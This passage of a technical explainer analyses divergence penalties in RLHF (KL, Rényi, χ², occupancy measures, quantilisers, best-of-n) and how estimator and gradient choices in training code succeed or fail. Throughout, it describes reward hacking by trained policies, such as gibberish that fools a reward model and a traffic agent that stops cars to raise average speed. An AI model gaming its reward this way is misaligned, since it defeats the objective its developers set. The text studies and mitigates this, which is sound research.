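In the example, this comes to 0.001 × 10^9, or about a million. *Rényi divergence* puts such numbers back on a scale of nats. For any order α above 1,

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ π(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1).

At order α = 2, the Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²), so the χ² of a million becomes 13.8 nats. The divergence never decreases as α increases. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the log of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. In the example, that limit is the log of a billion, or 20.7 nats.

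| Threshold | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 15.0 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

Moving the policy further into the tail reduced the KL penalty, but it increases the penalty at order 2. With a tail of t^−a, the penalty increases only if the order is above a/(a − 1). For example, with a tail of t^−3, the penalty still falls to zero at any order below 1.5.

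The difference also matters for harmful outputs. Suppose the reference model produces a certain harmful output once in a million samples, and we limit the divergence to 2.3 nats (the log of 10). The table gives the highest probability a policy within the limit could assign to that output.

| Divergence limited to 2.3 nats | Highest probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|
| KL | 20% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.3% |
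| Rényi, order 10 | 0.003% |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.001% |

### The optimal policy under a Rényi limit

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β). Zhang, Li and colleagues show that under a limit on Rényi divergence, the factor is instead proportional to

max(r(y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)).

The threshold t depends on the limit, and outputs that score below t get zero probability. At order 2, the factor is linear in the score above the threshold. The same form appears in χ² preference optimisation, which trains directly on preference pairs.

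Suppose an honest answer scores 5, a hacked one scores 50, and the reference model finds them equally likely. The exponential tilt at β = 1 makes the hacked answer 3.5 × 10^19 times as likely as the honest one. With t = 0, the factor is 10 at order 2 and 3.2 at order 3. This protection against high scores comes from replacing the exponential with a power. Zhang, Li and colleagues say that the truncation limits the influence of extreme rewards, but the truncation removes low scores.

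They also prove that if the reward's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the average reward. This covers heavy tails such as e^(−√t), for which KL fails, but not power laws such as t^−3. The theorem shows that the gain is finite, but its bound is too loose to help anyone choose a divergence limit. For θ = 1/2 and order 2, the constants in the proof allow a gain of more than 300 times the reward's scale at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero.

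A simpler inequality covers any reward with finite variance, including the power law in the example. A policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation under the reference model, multiplied by the square root of the policy's χ² divergence from that model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this bound. The reward in the example has a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising its average by 15 requires a χ² divergence of at least 300, or 5.7 nats at order 2.

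These guarantees apply to a hard limit. A Rényi penalty with a fixed β is weaker because it does little to stop a policy that *always* produces extreme scores. If a policy copies the reference model but keeps only outputs that score above t, its density ratio is the same for all of them. Its KL divergence and its Rényi divergence of every order are therefore log(1/p(t)), where p(t) is the reference model's chance of scoring above t. In the example, a policy that always scores above 100 has a divergence of 13.8 nats and an average reward of 150, while one that always scores above 10,000 has a divergence of 27.6 nats and an average reward of 15,000. For any heavy-tailed reward, the average reward eventually outgrows the penalty as t increases, so the penalised objective still has no maximum.

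Penalising χ² itself, without the logarithm, solves this problem if the reward has finite variance σ², because the gain minus the penalty then cannot exceed σ²/(4β). But this penalty also restricts ordinary learning much more. Since the order-2 Rényi divergence is at least as large as KL, χ² is at least e^KL − 1. A policy at 10 nats of KL, a common distance in RLHF, therefore has a χ² of at least 22,000.

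### Rényi penalties in training

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested Rényi penalties in the GRPO experiment described earlier, where raising the proxy scores to the power of 6, 8 or 10 made true quality collapse under a KL penalty. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they had first fine-tuned on a dialogue dataset. The proxy was a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, and the gold reward came from a stronger one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. They tried every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10, with the original scores and with each power. β was 1 throughout. Runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, and they tested the policy on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

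At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off instead of collapsing. Higher proxy rewards went with higher gold rewards across the observed range.

The second test was the TOMPA attack on a Skywork reward model. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 5,000 prompts, and an older OpenAssistant reward model supplied the gold reward. Under KL, the gold reward again rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, it rose along with the proxy reward and then levelled off. Extreme proxy scores were also less common, especially at order 4.

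These results fit the theory, but a stronger penalty could also explain them. Rényi divergence grows with its order, so keeping β at 1 penalised the same policy more heavily at higher orders. When a policy shifts a normal distribution of rewards without changing its variance, the divergence of order α is exactly α times the KL divergence. A run at order 10 and β = 1 would then have the same penalty as a KL run at β = 10. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made runs settle at an earlier point on the same gold-reward curve, so a run with such a penalty would also level off before any collapse. The steady relation between proxy and gold rewards fits both explanations, since it would also hold in a run that stopped before the gold reward's peak.

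KL runs at β = 2, 5 and 10, or a comparison of gold rewards at equal KL divergence, would help to separate the two explanations. Without either, the experiments show that Rényi penalties can prevent a collapse, but not that they allow more real improvement than a well-tuned KL penalty.

Another weakness is that the gold reward in both tests comes from a reward model. In the first test, this model belongs to the same Skywork family as the one that gave high rewards to TOMPA's gibberish. Human ratings, or even a look at the final texts, would be more convincing.

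A third test added heavy-tailed noise to the proxy reward and used orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Training was stable at every order, but there was no KL run for comparison. The noise averaged zero for every response, so favouring any one response would gain nothing from it. The test is therefore more about whether training can cope with noisy rewards than whether it resists reward hacking.

An estimate of these divergences from a small sample can easily miss the outputs that matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues estimated the divergence on 16 prompts. If a policy hacks once in a thousand outputs, a sample of 16 outputs contains no hack 98% of the time, and the estimate then looks harmless at any order.

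### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Limiting the average proxy reward doesn't ensure that the true reward improves. Laidlaw and colleagues address this with a definition of reward hacking that compares the policy with its starting point. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the paper, Laidlaw explains that a definition must specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how badly a policy must perform to count as hacking.

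They address the first problem by defining a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference model produces. This excludes, for example, the true reward with its sign flipped. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference model. This definition is narrower than the usual one, so a policy on Gao's curves that is past its peak but still better than the original is over-optimised but not reward hacking.

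The correlation can show faults that the average error doesn't. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge's mean squared error was only 0.004, but it scored bad outputs +1 when their true reward was −1. Its correlation with the true reward is −1, so it isn't a reasonable proxy. The small error was misleading because the true reward's variance was only 0.001.

If the correlation is ρ, a lower bound on the true reward follows in four steps.

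1. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference model. Call them u and v.
2. The quantity u − ρv then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ².
3. A policy can raise its average by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so E[u] − ρE[v] ≤ √((1 − ρ²)χ²).
4. Rearranging gives E[v] ≥ (E[u] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))/ρ.

This suggests maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. If the right-hand side in step 4 is above zero, the true reward has improved, even though nobody has measured it on the new policy.

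The bound guarantees improvement only for small changes to the policy. For a normally distributed proxy with a correlation of 0.8, the exponential tilt at β = 1 raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation and the true reward by at least 0.27. At β = 0.5, the proxy rises by 2, but under the bound the true reward could fall by as much as 3. The guarantee of improvement ends at a KL divergence of about 0.9 nats, and even a correlation of 0.99 extends it only to about 2.8 nats.

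At a correlation of 0.8, the optimal policy for χ² can raise the proxy by 1.9 standard deviations before the bound's guarantee ends, compared with 1.3 for the exponential tilt.

To estimate ρ, developers need gold scores for a sample of the reference model's outputs, which they can collect before training. But if the sample misses rare outputs with large errors, the estimate will be too high. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the lower bound sometimes can't rise above zero even when better policies exist. Maximising it would then keep the policy at the reference model, which avoids reward hacking but brings no improvement.

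### Visited states instead of actions

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend that the penalty compare the *occupancy measures* of the policy and the reference model. An occupancy measure is the distribution of how often a policy visits each state, or each combination of state and action. The usual penalty instead compares the actions that the two would take in each situation.

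A small change in an agent's actions can greatly change which states it visits. For example, an agent might start in a good state and have a 1% chance at each step of falling permanently into a bad one. If episodes last 100 steps on average, it spends about half its time in the bad state. Doubling the chance of falling to 2% adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step, but raises the time in the bad state to two thirds. Using a similar example, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions, however strong, can guarantee improvement in every environment. Their result covers KL, χ² and related divergences.

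The proof relies on averaging over steps. Summed over the whole episode, the divergence in this example is about 0.13 nats, which is harder to overlook and is another reason to monitor the total.

The states that two models visit can't be compared directly from the models' probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference model's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log of the ratio between how often the policy and the reference model visit a given state and action, and the reward can include a penalty based on that ratio.

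They tested this in four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic management, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. A fifth experiment used RLHF. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short journeys. Without a penalty, a car controlled by the policy stopped on the slip road, which let motorway traffic flow quickly while the cars behind it waited indefinitely.

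The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher rewards are better, and traffic and insulin scores are in thousands. The last two columns compare states together with actions.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Visits, KL | Visits, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
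| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

The results support comparing visited states more strongly than they support using χ². In the insulin task, penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while both penalties on visited states brought the score close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. Replacing KL with χ² made a large difference only in the tomato world. In the pandemic simulation, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on visited states alone.

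The results are optimistic for every method, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient by its true reward, which developers normally can't see. For the χ² penalty, they also had to clip the discriminator's term, since training crashed otherwise, and they discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². This removes some of the ratios that χ² is meant to penalise, although making the clipping range ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

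Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original discriminator had too little training. Policies could still visit states that the reference policy rarely or never visited, and training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced this. They also derived the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

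E[v] ≥ ρE[u] − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E[u]²).

This bound crosses zero at the same point as Laidlaw's, so both guarantee improvement for the same policies. For those policies, the newer bound guarantees a larger gain. Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is still no principled way to choose ρ when the true reward is unknown. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalising actions is the same as penalising visited states, so the only choice left is which divergence to use. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model against a small reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. With the best coefficients, GPT-4o-mini preferred the χ² policy to the reference model 52.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the KL policy. The difference is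 tiny, but one of the five KL runs fell to 12%, while all five χ² runs stayed between 52% and 54%.

The χ² penalty was also easier to tune. It beat the reference model at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. For language models, this ease of tuning is the best practical argument for χ² in these results, though the evidence comes from one small model and one pair of reward models.

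### Selecting from the reference model's own samples

Training can only encourage a policy to respect a limit on the density ratio. Selecting among the reference model's own samples guarantees one.

A *quantiliser* ranks the reference model's outputs by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the idea, from Jessica Taylor's work on safer alternatives to agents that maximise a goal. One of her examples is an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

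When q = 0.1, a quantiliser makes each output in the top tenth ten times as likely and gives the rest probability zero. No density ratio exceeds 1/q, so if a harm can't be negative, each output's contribution to its average grows by a factor of at most 1/q. The expected harm is then at most 1/q times the reference model's, even if the proxy ranks the most harmful outputs first. A quantiliser is also the limit of the Rényi approach as α goes to infinity, because the factor max(r − t, 0)^(1/(α−1)) becomes the same for every output above the threshold.

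The strength of the guarantee depends on how often the reference model produces harmful outputs. If one in a thousand of its outputs is harmful, q = 0.1 keeps the quantiliser's harmful share to at most 1%, but q = 0.001 allows every output to be harmful. A safe value of q therefore has to be much larger than the reference model's harmful share, which limits how much the quantiliser can improve on that model. The quantiliser should also select whole answers, because selecting each token from its own top tenth could make a 100-token answer up to 10^100 times as likely as under the reference model.

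*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the signal is wrong in 1% of states, and 10% of states show a reward of at least 0.9. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may end up in a faulty state whose true reward is 0. If it picks at random among the states showing at least 0.9, at most 10% of those are faulty, so its average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent can't stay in its chosen state for long.

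*Best-of-n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, also limits how much any output's probability can increase. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the reference model. Let u be an output's rank among the reference model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The density ratio is n × u^(n−1), and averaging its logarithm over best-of-n outputs gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If some outputs have equal scores, the divergence is lower.

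| n | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 2.11 |
| 256 | 256 | 4.55 | 4.85 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.21 | 8.52 |

With normally distributed rewards, best-of-n comes close to the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence. The best of 16 samples scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, and no policy with the same KL divergence can average more than 1.92. With the t^−3 tail, best-of-n needs about 1,800 samples and a KL divergence of 6.5 nats to achieve a gain of 15, whereas other policies can achieve it with almost no KL divergence.

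Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the gain from best-of-n grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ) for the tails their theorem covers. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but this conclusion concerns the proxy reward. The true reward can still decline, as it did in the earlier best-of-n simulations with heavy-tailed errors.

The useful number of samples also depends on the reward model's training data. Aouad and colleagues (2026) found that ten times as many comparisons justify 1.2 to 2.3 more nats of divergence, which corresponds to roughly three to ten times as many samples in best-of-n. A team that samples more without improving its reward model may just be selecting for the model's errors.

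A compromise is to draw n samples and pick one at random from the best k, which caps the density ratio at n/k. With 100 samples, picking from the best 10 instead of taking the single best lowers the cap from 100 to 10, but also lowers the average score.

Selection takes a lot of compute because every answer requires n samples, and the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per answer. Teams can avoid this repeated sampling by training a model to imitate the selected answers, but the cap then no longer holds, because the trained model may generalise to outputs that selection would almost never have produced.

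## Computing the penalty in training code

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible output. This is too many terms to compute, so training code has to estimate the sum from the policy's samples. Several popular ways of doing this produce a different penalty from the one in the formula, and one produces no penalty.

### Three estimators

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the code can work token by token. For each sampled token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed the estimators that programmers now call K1, K2 and K3:

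- K1 = −log ρ
- K2 = (log ρ)²/2
- K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 is the quantity that the KL divergence averages, so its average over the policy's samples equals the KL divergence. Single values are noisy, though, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that the estimate can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. K3 adds ρ − 1 to K1. This term averages zero because the reference probabilities sum to 1, so K3 has the same average as K1, but it is never negative. K2 is never negative either, but its average usually differs from the KL divergence.

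The table shows two cases, each with a vocabulary of only two tokens.

| Case | Policy | Reference | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| A, second token | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| B, first token | 0.01 | 0.5 | −3.91 | 7.65 | 45.1 |
| B, second token | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In case A, the true divergence is 0.14 nats, and K3 varies much less than K1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 compared with 0.55. In case B, the true divergence is 0.64 nats, and K3 varies much more, with a standard deviation of 4.5 compared with 0.46 for K1. The token with a K3 of 45.1 appears only 1% of the time but accounts for 71% of K3's average. More than a third of 100-token batches don't contain that token, and in those batches K3 averages 0.19 nats.

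*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists two advantages of K3 over K1, which are that it has lower variance and is never negative. Its variance is lower only while the policy stays close to the reference model. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used K1, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used K3.

### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

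To apply the penalty, training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. Changing the parameters changes the estimate K for each output, and it also changes how often each output appears. The gradient of the average therefore has two parts:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇log π(y)].

Programmers can put the estimate in the loss or subtract it from the reward. If it is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first part of the gradient, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. If it is in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number, and reinforcement learning supplies only the second part. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show what goes wrong when code differentiates an estimate in the loss, a practice they found in several open-source projects.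 For a single choice y, the main combinations work out as follows.

1. **K1 in the loss.** The reference model is frozen, so ∇K1 = ∇log π(y). Its average is Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y), which is the gradient of 1, or zero. The penalty adds noise but has no average effect at any β.
2. **K1 in the reward.** Since the first part is zero, the second part is the whole gradient, and the penalty is correct.
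3. **K3 in the loss.** The gradient of ρ is −ρ ∇log π(y), and the −log ρ term again averages zero. This leaves −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). Training minimises a KL divergence, but with the two models swapped.
4. **K3 in the reward.** The extra ρ contributes the same expression with the opposite sign. Training therefore minimises the correct divergence *minus* the swapped one, so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model.

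The first token of case B shows how the last combination fails. With K1 in the reward, the policy gets a bonus of 3.91β for writing a token it now almost never writes. With K3, it loses 45.1β, which is 4.5 points at β = 0.1, while a correct answer earns only 1. Training then makes the token even rarer, so the penalty is larger the next time the policy writes it.

Using K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Differentiating (log ρ)²/2 gives log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which is also what K1 gives in the reward. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 for language models that don't generate text token by token and so need an estimate for the whole answer at once. K3 would be risky there because it contains ρ itself, which is about 485 million when log ρ is 20 nats.

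Most papers on this topic call KL(π ‖ π_ref) the "reverse" KL, but Tang and Munos use that term for KL(π_ref ‖ π).

### What the swapped divergence allows

The swapped and ordinary divergences are both minimised at π = π_ref, but they lead to different policies once there is a reward. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the swapped divergence as β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where r(y) is the reward and the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

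Swapping the divergence can make reward hacking much more common. Suppose ordinary answers score 0, a hacked answer scores 1, and β is 0.1. If the hack is very rare under the reference model and the policy writes it with probability h, the swapped divergence is about −log(1 − h). The best policy maximises h + 0.1 log(1 − h), which gives h = 0.9. This result doesn't depend on exactly how rare the hack is under the reference model, so even a one-in-a-trillion hack would make up about 90% of the outputs. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the same hack would appear about once in 45 million outputs.

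The ordinary penalty penalises the policy for writing abnormal answers, while the swapped one mainly keeps it from losing normal ones. The example treats a whole answer as one choice, but real code applies K3 to each token, so a hack that needs many unusual tokens is penalised more than one that needs a single token. The hack still has to be sampled by chance before training can reinforce it.

### Tokens that lead to later divergence

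*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward-model score usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. A KL term in the loss penalises each token only for its own divergence. Suppose the policy and the reference model both open with "Well" half the time, but after "Well" the policy diverges by 10 nats. A token-level loss does not discourage "Well", although avoiding it would remove all 10 nats.

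The correct gradient weights each token by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the answer. Using k1 in the reward produces this weighting if the algorithm credits earlier tokens with later rewards and penalties.

Tang and Munos tested how much these mistakes matter by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. At β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same training reward at each KL divergence, probably because the two divergences are nearly equal when the models are close. K1 in the loss gave the least reward for its divergence.

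In a second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, so the divergence was large at the start. Training with K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient worked better, and the full gradient for whole answers worked best.

### Shah's comparison of four configurations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The reward was an automatic check of the final answer. They tried β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and sampled each batch from the current policy.

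| Configuration | What the average gradient minimises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable at some β |
| K3 in the reward | The correct divergence minus the swapped one | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | The swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about the values in between. Where training was stable, the results resembled those without a penalty, as the derivation predicts.

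Both stable configurations worked better with smaller β. K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss on mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.2% in mathematics and 19.1% in the sciences. For Llama, it was 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences, so the results don't show that a correct gradient is especially good for generalisation.

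Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss restores both parts of the gradient. At β = 0.1, this also performed better than K3 in the loss alone, which supports the view that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Equal values of β don't give equally strong penalties when the penalties measure different things, and since a smaller β helped both methods, the penalty may have restricted training more with K3 in the loss. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or with each method at its best β, would be fairer. Shah and colleagues also looked at the policy's entropy and its swapped divergence but couldn't explain the gap with either. Because the reward came from checking the answer, the experiments provide little evidence about which configuration best prevents the hacking of a learned reward.

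Large training runs are often *asynchronous*: a slightly outdated copy of the policy generates the answers while the current one trains. Shah and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at β = 0.005 and three levels of delay, and with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. None of the four configurations has a correct gradient in this setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still kept training stable. Training was unstable with the other two configurations and without a penalty. K1 in the reward again did better on the final tests of the MATH model.

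Group-normalised advantages complicate the choice. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, both are scaled by the same factor, which avoids the shifting balance described earlier. But if all eight answers in a group are correct, only their penalties differ, and dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to unit standard deviation, however small they are. Shah's main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

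### Correcting for an older policy

Even without asynchronous generation, GRPO usually takes several training steps on each batch, so the answers come from an older policy, π_old. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that each K3 term then needs the weight w = π/π_old, which GRPO leaves out.

The weight w also corrects the gradient. The term in K3 that can become very large is ρ, but w × ρ equals π_ref/π_old, which doesn't depend on the current parameters and so has zero gradient. The remaining gradient is w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, which is correct for that token. For the first token of case B with w = 1, plain K3 in the loss pushes the token's log-probability up with a coefficient of 49β, compared with 3.9β for the corrected version. The code has to differentiate through w even when its value is 1, or the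 correction doesn't work.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open model, adopts this correction. It attributes noisy updates and unstable training to plain K3 when the policy gives a token a far lower probability than the reference model does. The correction treats each token separately, so it still ignores how a token affects later ones. The report also recommends a weak penalty or none for some domains, such as mathematics.

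*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) kept its reinforcement learning settings close to those of earlier models. Its developers then merged more than ten specialist models into one by minimising the KL divergence from the merged model to each specialist. They found single-token estimates too noisy, so they computed the divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops the same idea. The text before each position is still sampled, but the divergence for the next token is computed exactly.

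Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 52% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition when trained with their method, compared with 47% for DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, and 41% for GRPO itself. Each score is from the method's best checkpoint. Their method also changed the clipping and used a moving reference, so the gain can't be attributed to the corrected penalty alone.

### Clipping is not a penalty for leaving the reference model

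PPO and GRPO also limit how far the policy moves from π_old, the policy that generated the batch. With the usual *clipping* range of 20%, raising a good token's probability beyond 1.2 times its value under π_old brings no further gain in the objective. The limit resets with every batch, so after 50 batches a token could be 1.2^50, or about 9,100, times as likely as at the start without any update exceeding the limit.

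He, Qu and colleagues, in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, distinguish the KL penalty towards the initial model, which is meant to reduce reward hacking, from clipping towards the current policy, which is meant to keep updates stable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses another method to keep updates stable, skipping below-average answers whose probability has already changed too much since the model wrote them.

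A paper that mentions "KL" may mean either of the two. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves that a limit on K3 between the current and previous policies is equivalent to clipping with a particular range. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has a KL penalty towards the policy that generated the batch, with β = 0.04. Removing this penalty made the error grow during training when rewards were sparse. That is good evidence for keeping updates small, but it doesn't test whether a penalty prevents over-optimisation.

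### Moving the reference model

Some teams reset the reference model during training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues do this either after a set number of steps or when a moving average of the KL per token passes a target. Under the second rule, passing the target resets the point from which the KL is measured, so the penalty controls the speed of the drift but not the total distance.

With normally distributed rewards, ten rounds at β = 0.5 that each reach their optimum leave the policy 2 nats from the latest reference but 200 nats from the original model. Resets also reduce the penalty on established hacks. If the original model writes a hack one time in a million, a policy that always writes it is 13.8 nats from that model. After a reset to a policy that writes the hack 10% of the time, always writing it is only 2.3 nats from the new reference.

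*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy. The reference then moves smoothly instead of in jumps, but it still follows the policy.

Ma and colleagues ask the original model to correct each of the policy's answers as lightly as possible, and train the policy towards the corrected version. The reward and the KL divergence both kept rising, unlike with a fixed penalty. The correction step should catch garbled text but is less likely to catch a fluent hack. The method also discards any correction that scores lower than the policy's answer, so fixing a hack has no effect if it lowers the proxy reward.

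### Auditing a training run

- **Which model does the penalty refer to?** Look for the checkpoint in the code and check whether it ever changes.
- **Which estimator, and where?** K1 in the reward is the safest default, and K3 in the loss needs the weight w. In the verl library, Shah and colleagues recommend turning on KL in the reward and setting the penalty type to "kl", which selects K1.
- **Who wrote the tokens?** The documentation page PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that K3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution that the code treats as the policy. Tokens from an older copy, or arguments in the wrong order, still give a plausible positive number.
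- **Does the penalty pull?** Take a checkpoint that has already drifted, set the reward to zero and train on the penalty alone. The KL divergence should fall. In a small test by Tang and Munos, it rose with K1 in the loss. The logged KL in an ordinary run won't reveal this mistake, because the estimate can be right while its gradient is wrong.
- **What are the units?** Find out whether the code sums or averages over tokens, and whether it normalises the reward before or after subtracting the penalty. Either choice can change what a given β means.
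- **Are there extreme values?** Log the largest K3 in each batch as well as the mean. A few tokens near 45 can dominate an update while the average still looks normal.

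## Whether to keep the penalty when answers can be checked automatically

To apply a KL penalty, the training system has to keep a copy of the reference model and run it on every answer the policy writes. Many developers have decided that the penalty isn't worth the extra memory and compute for the large class of tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The score is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call training on these scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR).

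Two of the usual reasons for a penalty are weaker when answers can be checked automatically. The score has a ceiling, so it can't have a heavy upper tail. There is also no learned reward model whose errors grow as the policy moves away from familiar text. Unusual reasoning doesn't change whether the final answer to an equation is correct.

### Why many recipes dropped it

*DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, removed the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed *DAPO* in removing it. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, did the same on the grounds that with GRPO the policy diverges substantially despite the penalty, and that the reference copy takes more computing time than it is worth.

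Magistral's first reason, that the policy moves far despite the penalty, shows only that the penalty was weak. A stronger one might still help. GRPO's usual K3 term in the loss may be partly responsible, since it penalises the KL divergence with the policy and reference model swapped. The argument about computing time is sounder, because computing a penalty that hardly restrains the policy is wasteful.

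The best evidence that training can do without a penalty comes from long runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a recipe called ScaleRL and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, in which performance stayed close to a curve extrapolated from earlier in training. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) lists ScaleRL among the projects that got good results without a KL penalty.

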